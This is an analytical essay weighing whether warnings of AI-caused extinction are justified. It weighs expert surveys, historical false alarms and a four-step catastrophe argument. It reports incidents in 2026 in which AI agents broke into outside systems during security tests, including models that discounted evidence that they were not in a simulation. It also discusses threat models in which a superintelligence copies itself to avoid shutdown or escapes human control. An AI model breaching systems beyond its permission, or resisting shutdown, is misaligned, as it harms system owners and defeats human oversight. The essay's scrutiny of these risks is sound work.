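By then models had already broken into real systems. The best-known case is the July intrusion into Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent by OpenAI but found it "mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously". A month later OpenAI described the incident as a warning shot to the world, according to *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Muncaster, 2026).

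Other companies had similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that they weren't. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had done something similar. In June, an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

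These incidents bear out a fairly specific old warning. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot, if nobody took special precautions, "will try to break into other machines and make copies of itself". This was an early version of the argument from instrumental convergence. In 2026, models that had been assigned a test to complete attacked strangers' computers, which critics had thought far-fetched for a machine with a task as harmless as chess. *AI 2027* had also described coding agents that would turn out to be good hackers.

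The rest of Omohundro's warning has much less support. He expected machines to spread copies of themselves, resist being switched off and gather resources for their own sake, while the companies describe models that went too far in pursuing a task. The models were also taking security tests, so hacking was part of the assigned work. In Anthropic's cases, people had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet.

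The harm was tiny compared with what the extinction statement describes. Nobody is known to have died, and the companies could still study, retrain or withdraw the models afterwards. The incidents showed that people who warned that AI agents would get into systems they weren't supposed to access were right, but what the incidents imply about extinction is a separate question.

### The sceptics' record

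Sceptics have also made wrong predictions, sometimes just as confidently. On a podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that if someone pushes a table, an object on it will move too. He thought no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what would happen to the object.

Since Marcus's article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared in March 2022, deep learning, the method behind today's AI, has produced systems far beyond those of that year. But Marcus gave no date or measure, and he can point out that models still make things up, a problem he had complained about. By the standard that excuses the pause letter, his title is too vague to score.

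In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. AI did win gold by then, so their Brier scores on this question are about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. One unlikely event doesn't refute a low probability, but both groups also underestimated AI on other tests. Lifland wrote in July 2022 that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress" on two of those tests.

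These failures concern what AI can do. Sceptics' failed forecasts about danger are much harder to find, because people who think AI is safe rarely say which accidents won't happen by which date. Critics who complain that extinction warnings can't be tested could help by making testable predictions of safety.

### Older predictions of doom

Critics also compare AI warnings with earlier scares. The political scientist John Mueller has collected failed predictions of doom for decades, and his book *Atomic Obsession* (2010) contains many about nuclear weapons. Three of them show how differently a prediction can fail:

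- In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race continued.
- In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today.
- In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison thought a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not, "on the current path".

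Snow was wrong to be certain, although the Cuban missile crisis two years later came close enough to nuclear war to frighten everyone involved. Kennedy described a possibility, and governments then negotiated a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Mueller doubts that such efforts mattered much, because he thinks nuclear weapons are expensive and nearly useless and most countries never wanted them. Allison's forecast was conditional, and governments did secure a good deal of nuclear material after 2004, so he can say that the path changed, though nobody can check that by looking at what happened.

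Mueller's examples are a good reason to discount anybody who is sure that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but a much weaker reason to discount a 10% estimate. They also don't show that nuclear weapons were safe.

The railway and electricity scares are a worse match, because no serious person seems to have expected either technology to end humanity. The Victorian alarm about "railway madness" was false, but it concerned a few violent passengers, and the remedy was a by-law that confined insane people to a separate carriage. New Yorkers who demanded that companies bury their overhead wires were partly right, since the wires did kill people.

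A closer parallel is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, fearing it would create a black hole that would swallow the earth. Physicists had already examined the possibility and agreed there was no danger. AI researchers have reached no such agreement about AI, and some of the most eminent warn of the danger themselves.

### When prevention works

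The millennium bug is the favourite example of a technological panic, and the hardest to judge. Programmers began repairing old software years before 2000, and common estimates put the worldwide cost at several hundred billion dollars. A UN-backed international centre tracked each country's progress, and Russia and the United States cooperated so that neither would mistake a computer error for a missile attack. By late 1999 many governments were confident that nothing terrible would happen, while much of the public still expected chaos.

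New Year's Day 2000 would have been quiet whether the Y2K danger was imaginary or programmers had fixed it. Telling the two apart requires looking at places that didn't make the repairs. Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less than the United States and also had little trouble, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But they depended less on old computer systems, and they benefited from repairs that foreign companies had made to the software they used.

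Errors that went uncorrected are better evidence that the fault was real and could do serious harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date change, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. The wilder predictions, of planes falling from the sky and missiles launching themselves, were probably always false.

People who warn about AI sometimes hope to argue that nothing happened because they spoke up. That defence doesn't work for the pause letter, because companies did not pause. It might work for narrower warnings. If developers respond to warnings by training models to refuse to help make biological weapons, and this prevents an attack, the warnings will look like false alarms. To claim credit, the developers would need to show that the same model could and would have helped without that training.

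Programmers knew how to fix the Y2K date bug and could test their fixes, but there is no agreed method for making superintelligence safe. If it arrives and causes no disaster, people may never agree on whether alignment research worked or the danger was overstated.

### What the lists leave out

Like Garfinkel, Mueller looked for failures, so his list can't show how often such predictions fail. If 50 warnings on a list proved false, the failure rate would still depend on whether people had given 55 warnings in all or 5,000.

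Correct warnings are easy to find. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers called it speculation. Scientists found a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed two years later to phase the gases out. In January 1986 engineers advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger because cold weather could stop its rubber seals from working. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded the next day, killing all seven people aboard. These warnings rarely appear on lists of panics because people remember the ozone hole and the explosion rather than the disputes that came before them.

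People who warn about AI are also selective in their examples. *AI 2027* presents Kokotajlo as a credible forecaster by citing his 2021 scenario, which correctly predicted $100 million training runs and limits on AI chip exports. It concedes that he got many things wrong, but doesn't list them beside the successes.

It would be just as easy to compile a list of failed reassurances. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and within weeks Leo Szilard worked out the principle of the nuclear chain reaction. Such a list would make caution look wise every time, and would be no better as evidence than Mueller's. Complete track records of the kind Grace proposed would avoid this problem, but people have kept them for AI on any significant scale for only a few years, and most of the forecasts that matter aren't due yet.

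## Whether the claim of a threat to humanity is justified

Nobody has yet built the kind of AI that the extinction warnings are about, so even a complete record of past warnings couldn't settle whether these are right. People have to judge the reasons behind them. How strong the reasons need to be depends on the claim, because someone who calls AI a threat to humanity may mean any of these:

- AI could cause human extinction.
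- The chance of this is high enough to make reducing it a priority.
- It will probably happen within ten years.

To show that extinction is possible, someone only has to describe a way it could happen that doesn't contradict anything we know.

To show that the threat to humanity from AI should be a priority, people who warn of it need a probability with reasons behind it, and a view of how small a probability can safely be ignored. In *Big bang, low bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less probable it has to be before we can ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the real chance at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flying as a very rough upper limit, which is about one serious accident in 10 million flights. The limit is hard to apply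 because Price doesn't say what would count as one "flight" of AI, but on almost any reading it is far below the 5 or 10% chance of extinction that many AI researchers give.

Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on people who want to set the concern aside. That seems right for deciding whether to study the danger, but it's less convincing as an argument for expensive precautions, whose value depends on how much they would reduce the risk.

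Few well-known warnings are as strong as "probably within ten years". Hubinger puts the risk at "more than 10%", and Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain, but only if somebody builds superintelligence.

### The argument in four steps

Swoboda and colleagues, who took the distraction claim apart premise by premise, also set out the main argument for catastrophe. In condensed form it goes like this:

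1. AI comes to exceed humans at virtually all mental tasks.
2. Its aims are not reliably the ones its makers intended.
3. It gains the means to act on them.
4. Humans fail to stop it.

The conclusion needs all four steps. Its probability is therefore the probability of each step, given the ones before it, multiplied together. If the steps were all equally probable, each would need these values:

| Probability of catastrophe | Probability of each step |
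|---|---|
| 50% | 84% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 18% |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.1% differ by a factor of 100 on the outcome, but only by a factor of about three on each step.

This arithmetic can mislead, because splitting an argument into many steps makes its conclusion look improbable if we forget that the later steps become more probable once the earlier ones have happened. The table also covers only one route to disaster. Swoboda and colleagues describe another, in which people use AI to make weapons. In 2022 researchers showed that a system for designing medicines could instead design thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. This kind of misuse doesn't require a superintelligent machine or one with bad aims.

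### AI that exceeds humans

The best evidence that AI could soon exceed humans comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that led the *AI 2027* forecasters to bring their dates forward. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

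METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number, to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR thinks the 1.4 figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

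Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its estimate of how much of the speed-up came from AI is a guess.

The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether the model has succeeded. News readers could easily miss this limit. AP (2026), for example, reported simply that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

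Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If the extra speed comes only from better methods, those have to improve two to three times as fast for the total to double. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

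rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments grows as before, doubling the rate of research takes 2² = 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times. Cotra raises the latter figure to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She finds it striking that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

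The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because people judge their own productivity badly. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. They were using much weaker AI, but Anthropic's staff could be making a similar mistake.

If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, progress could become extremely fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that if it comes that quickly it will probably kill everyone. METR found no obvious bottleneck to research speeding up further in the next year. But one doubling is a weak basis for extrapolation, as Mowshowitz concedes by calling the extrapolation naive. The prediction that everyone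 would probably die also depends on the other steps of the argument, which METR's estimate of speed doesn't cover.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who expect AI to keep improving quickly, raise the main objection. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with a checkable answer and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

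This is compatible with METR's finding, because AI might double the pace of work that a computer can score but be poor at choosing what to investigate. However, a computer can score a good deal of AI research, such as work on making models cheaper to train. The rejected papers show what agents could do at one point in a year of rapid progress, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better models.

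Fast progress doesn't mean that today's models are about to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Aims that nobody intended

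Stuart Russell compares the problem of specifying an AI's aims to that of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Developers train a model on many examples of good behaviour and have to hope that it will also behave well in situations unlike the examples.

Anthropic's research in 2026 gives reasons for worry and some for hope. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although the training situations were very different from those in the test. Training the models directly on cases like those in the test also improved their scores, but not their behaviour in separate audits. In December Jack Lindsey wrote, in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team,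 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". His team, which studies what happens inside the models, had found that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A team explaining its priorities has some reason to stress the problem it works on. But Anthropic sells these models, so it has a stronger reason to play the problem down. The finding matters because developers would have had no safe way to rehearse a situation in which a model could take control from humans.

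Still, a model that generalizes poorly will not necessarily try to take over. If its training fails in an unfamiliar setting, it may become rude, careless or useless. To cause a catastrophe, it would also need lasting aims that it pursues against opposition. Instrumental convergence would explain why a model with such aims might seek power, but nobody found lasting aims in the agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026.

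Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about values such as not killing everybody. The usual reply is that a system could understand a value without acting on it, just as a confidence trickster may understand his victim's feelings very well without caring about them. A clever machine might therefore not care about human values, but it doesn't follow that a machine trained on human writing and rewarded for decent behaviour would be indifferent to them. There is good evidence that developers can't yet make a model's aims reliable, but much weaker evidence that the failures would lead it to seek power.

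### The means to act

Swoboda and colleagues think a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion with persuasive messages and find unknown flaws in bank and military software. AI models already find such flaws, and in 2026 some used stolen access to get into real companies' systems. None got control of anything like a weapon or a power grid.

Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity, make its chips and build its data centres. They thought it would understand this and protect humanity, much as people have reason to protect the plants that produce their oxygen. But that protection would last only until machines could do the work themselves, and it would cover only as many people as the machines needed. The machines could also depend on those people without leaving them free.

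Yann LeCun offers a different reassurance, which *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs from an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and thinks it will block such attempts as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects new techniques to spread through the industry too fast for any one attacker to keep an advantage. As evidence, he says people have always found countermeasures to new technology.

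On the same podcast, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that this history is misleading, because people could recover from every earlier failure and couldn't recover from this one. LeCun's defence might stop most attacks and still fail once. But Yampolskiy sets a very demanding standard when he says that safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more. Banks run on faulty software and stay in business because other safeguards catch most of the errors.

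### Whether humans could stop it

Many people think that humanity would get several chances to prevent a disaster. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, people shouldn't build one. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice a machine trying to kill them and turn it off. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because people might misuse it.) Richards and his co-authors add that people could refuse to automate the whole economy or to give AI control of weapons.

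Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument and find it weakest for the period after a superintelligence exists. Such a system could anticipate being switched off, so it might copy itself to many places beforehand. It might also become so entangled in power grids and finance that switching it off would do great damage. Swoboda and colleagues think people have a better chance of stopping it before it is built, but only if people can recognise that the next system will be dangerous and rivals then cooperate. Large models have gained abilities their makers didn't predict, and no leading laboratory joined the pause requested in the open letter of March 2023.

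Their analysis relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A system that greatly exceeds humans at planning will make better plans, but good plans still fail for lack of materials, time or luck. They also treat the arrival of superintelligence as a single moment. If AI improves gradually, people will probably catch weaker systems misbehaving first, as happened in 2026, and can learn from those failures. METR's findings are a reason not to rely on this, because the faster AI improves, the less time there is between a failure that people can learn from and one they can't.

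Ball argues that the machines were never out of control during the intrusion into Hugging Face. He cites Mitchell's point that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball writes that the operators could have stopped it at any time "had they been paying attention". But they were not, and being able to stop a model helps only if someone knows when to do it.

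Ball's explanation resembles what Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty. On this view, AI becomes dangerous only when people are careless, ignorant, greedy or malicious. We already have good reasons to guard against those failings, so we don't need to spend much on studying superintelligence or a machine takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that ordinary precautions would prevent much of the harm, but they reject the argument's conclusion. Someone has to study the extreme cases to work out which human failings would matter most. Several groups of researchers could each act sensibly and still create a danger when others combine their results. If the argument's defenders reply that combining the results was careless, they come close to counting every disaster as human frailty, and then we can't use the argument to decide what to do. People may also be unable to overcome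 their failings. Even among leading experts, Hinton and LeCun disagree so much about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

The incidents of 2026 support both sides. A properly sealed test environment would have prevented some of them, and engineers can check a network connection without a theory of superintelligence. But they would hardly know to isolate a language model during testing unless somebody had first taken seriously the idea that it might break out.

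### How everyone would die

The four steps end with humans losing control. Extinction would also require the machines to kill everyone, and Marcus's main objection concerns this further step. He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but he writes that even if it wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how this leads to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He says he has never seen anyone who warns of extinction do so "with nuance and sophistication". He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt, but finds its account of the extinction itself weak and unconvincing. In his view, these writers imagine a war between humans and machines without knowing how wars work, and they underrate humanity.

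People who share Yudkowsky's view usually answer with an analogy to chess. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves, but can safely predict that the grandmaster will win. The analogy is limited, because a chess player wins by trapping one king. A machine could defeat every army on earth and still leave millions of people alive, since killing everyone means reaching 8 billion people, some of them on remote islands or in submarines.

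A better reply is that extinction might not require a war. Machines that kept expanding their factories and power stations could eventually make the planet uninhabitable for people. An engineered disease might kill most people first. Marcus is right, though, that nobody has worked out such a scenario in convincing detail.

Marcus's objection directly weakens Hubinger's statement that AI "could kill all humans" and the 2023 extinction statement. It does much less to rule out humanity permanently losing control of its future, which most philosophers also count as an existential catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve that term mainly for extinction, because that is what most people in the debate discuss. Under that definition, Marcus's objection matters more, and anyone who warns of extinction should explain how AI could cause it.

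### Whose expertise counts

Ball complains that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best whether it will destroy us. He writes that nobody asked how Hubinger arrived at his number, which seems "plucked out of thin air". He adds that Hinton's claims about machine consciousness dismay cognitive scientists, and that Demis Hassabis's forecast of an end to all disease within about a decade dismays drug developers. Marcus also sees little reason to think that people at AI companies understand how the world works outside their technical field.

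The objection is sound for some steps of the argument. An alignment researcher at Anthropic knows a lot about how reliably a model follows its training and how fast the next model is improving, but has no special knowledge of whether governments would react in time, how an army would defend itself or how a disease would spread. Hubinger's 10% estimate combines all of these, so his expertise supports only part of it.

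But Ball's argument also applies to the sceptics, since cognitive scientists and science writers aren't experts on an unprecedented conflict with machines either. Some of the warnings also come from university researchers, such as Russell and Yoshua Bengio, rather than from industry. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price points to the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch. They had designed the part that failed, and a NASA official told them he was "appalled" by their advice. Price admits that AI experts are less directly connected to the danger they warn about. The engineers also gave a reason that others could examine, and people who warn about AI deserve a hearing if they do the same.

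### Institutions that set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so a normal technology can still have enormous effects. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", which they think both hopeful and fearful visions of AI do.

Kapoor and colleagues, including Bommasani, now place views of AI on a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the obstacles to this. They put many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics in the corner for people who take the power seriously but not the obstacles, because both groups expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The opposite corner holds people who want to protect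 existing jobs and institutions from change. They place themselves in the corner for people who take both seriously, which they think is nearly empty.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but companies must still test the drugs on people, which takes years. They also ask how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe. They expect human and organisational change to set the pace in most other fields too. For safety, they favour many layers of defence, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected layer.

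Kapoor and colleagues' account of slow adoption is persuasive about benefits and jobs, because a hospital can refuse to buy a system or take ten years to learn how to use it. It is less persuasive about catastrophe, because an AI agent can break into a network whose owner never adopted it, and a company that uses AI to build better AI needs permission from few outsiders. People who warn of catastrophe could therefore accept this account of how hospitals adopt AI and still fear what happens inside AI laboratories.

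However, a machine trying to take over would need factories, mines and power stations, which take years to build, and someone might notice. Resilience would also help, since well-defended computers and laboratories would make it harder for either a machine or a terrorist to gain the means to act. Kapoor and colleagues don't claim the risk is zero. They disagree with Yudkowsky most sharply about the remedy, because they think many of the industry's critics rely too much on slowing AI down.

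### What experts say when asked

The best-known survey of AI researchers is the one that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in autumn 2023. They wrote to authors of papers at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, or about 15%. Different respondents answered different versions of the question about extinction:

| What probability do you put on... | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16.2% |
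| human inability to control future AI causing the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Extinction through loss of control (the middle row) can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, which includes it, yet its median was twice as high. The researchers probably had no settled number in mind and gave a larger one when the description was more vivid.

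The survey is now three years old, and most respondents had never used an AI agent that could do a day's work. Other groups gave much lower figures at the time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. More recent figures from individuals are higher. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". But journalists choose interviewees for their striking views, so such figures can't show what researchers across the field now think.

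Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at the beliefs behind the numbers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied, or 10%. They rated their agreement with nine statements. These were the most relevant results:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% |
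| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% |

The shares of respondents who agreed with the statements on concern and on overstatement add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. This is reasonable, since a person can think Yudkowsky exaggerates and still want researchers to work on the problem.

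Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool usually also thought that the risks were overstated and that a bad system could be switched off, while those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to think the opposite. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

Field suggests explaining these ideas better, which assumes that ignorance causes the lack of concern. It could be the other way round, because people who find a danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it. The sample is also too small to say much about particular groups. Every average Field reports for safety researchers is consistent with a group of only seven people, most of whom came from a fellowship that trains people in AI safety. The response rate was 10%, and people with strong views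 may have been more likely to reply, as they may have been in 2023.

To find out why experts disagree about existential risk from AI, Koçak and colleagues used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, which included 209 conclusions about that risk. The software then compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions and classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory. The guests mostly disagreed about what will happen and what would cause it, and seldom about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what today's AI can do, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

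One host chose the guests, and the software often had to supply premises they left unstated. Even so, the result is encouraging, because evidence can in principle settle a forecast or a causal claim more easily than a clash of values.

### What a figure like 10% can convey

People can check a forecaster's 10% chance of rain against how often it rained after such forecasts, but they have no comparable record for a probability of extinction. A survey's median of 5% is only the middle answer among the people surveyed.

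Ball writes that plucking a number out of the air "is not how probabilities work". That is true of measured frequencies, but people also use probabilities to express how strongly they believe something, and often have to. Price points out that the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and somebody still had to decide whether to launch.

A speaker who uses 10% in this way can honestly mean that they expect humanity to survive but wouldn't be astonished if it didn't. A person who means it should also support some precautions that someone whose estimate is 0.01% would reject. The figure isn't evidence that anyone has measured the danger or that experts agree, and it doesn't rule out a true figure of 3% or 30%. Averaging many guesses doesn't produce a measurement either, because the people guessing have read the same books and share the same blind spots.

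Hubinger could make his estimate more useful by giving a probability for each step of the argument. Critics could then dispute the weakest step, and readers would know which new evidence should change the overall estimate. For instance, METR's assessment should raise his probability that AI will exceed humans soon, but it shouldn't by itself change his view of whether such AI would be hostile.

### How far the reasons go

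The claim that AI could cause human extinction is justified. The critics give good reasons to doubt several steps in the argument, but they do not show that any step is impossible.

The claim that the risk should be a priority is also reasonable, though less secure. Someone who is now 90% sure that AI will come to exceed humans would have to put the other three steps at about 10% each to keep the probability of catastrophe below 0.1%. That is hard to defend for the step about unintended aims, since Anthropic itself reports that alignment training often fails to carry over. Marcus's objection should lower her estimate for extinction further, but the reduction would have to be enormous to bring it near the level of risk that Price thinks acceptable. A priority needn't be the top priority, and people can still disagree about how much to give up to reduce the risk.

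The evidence doesn't support the claim that extinction is likely within ten years. Even if the first step has a probability of 90%, the other three would each need about 82% to make a loss of control more likely than not. All four would have to happen by 2036, and the AI systems would then have to kill everyone. Nobody has published evidence nearly strong enough to justify such a high probability that AI would gain the means to take over, or that people would fail to stop it. Anthropic's redactions are unlikely to hide such evidence, since METR was investigating how fast the company's research is going.
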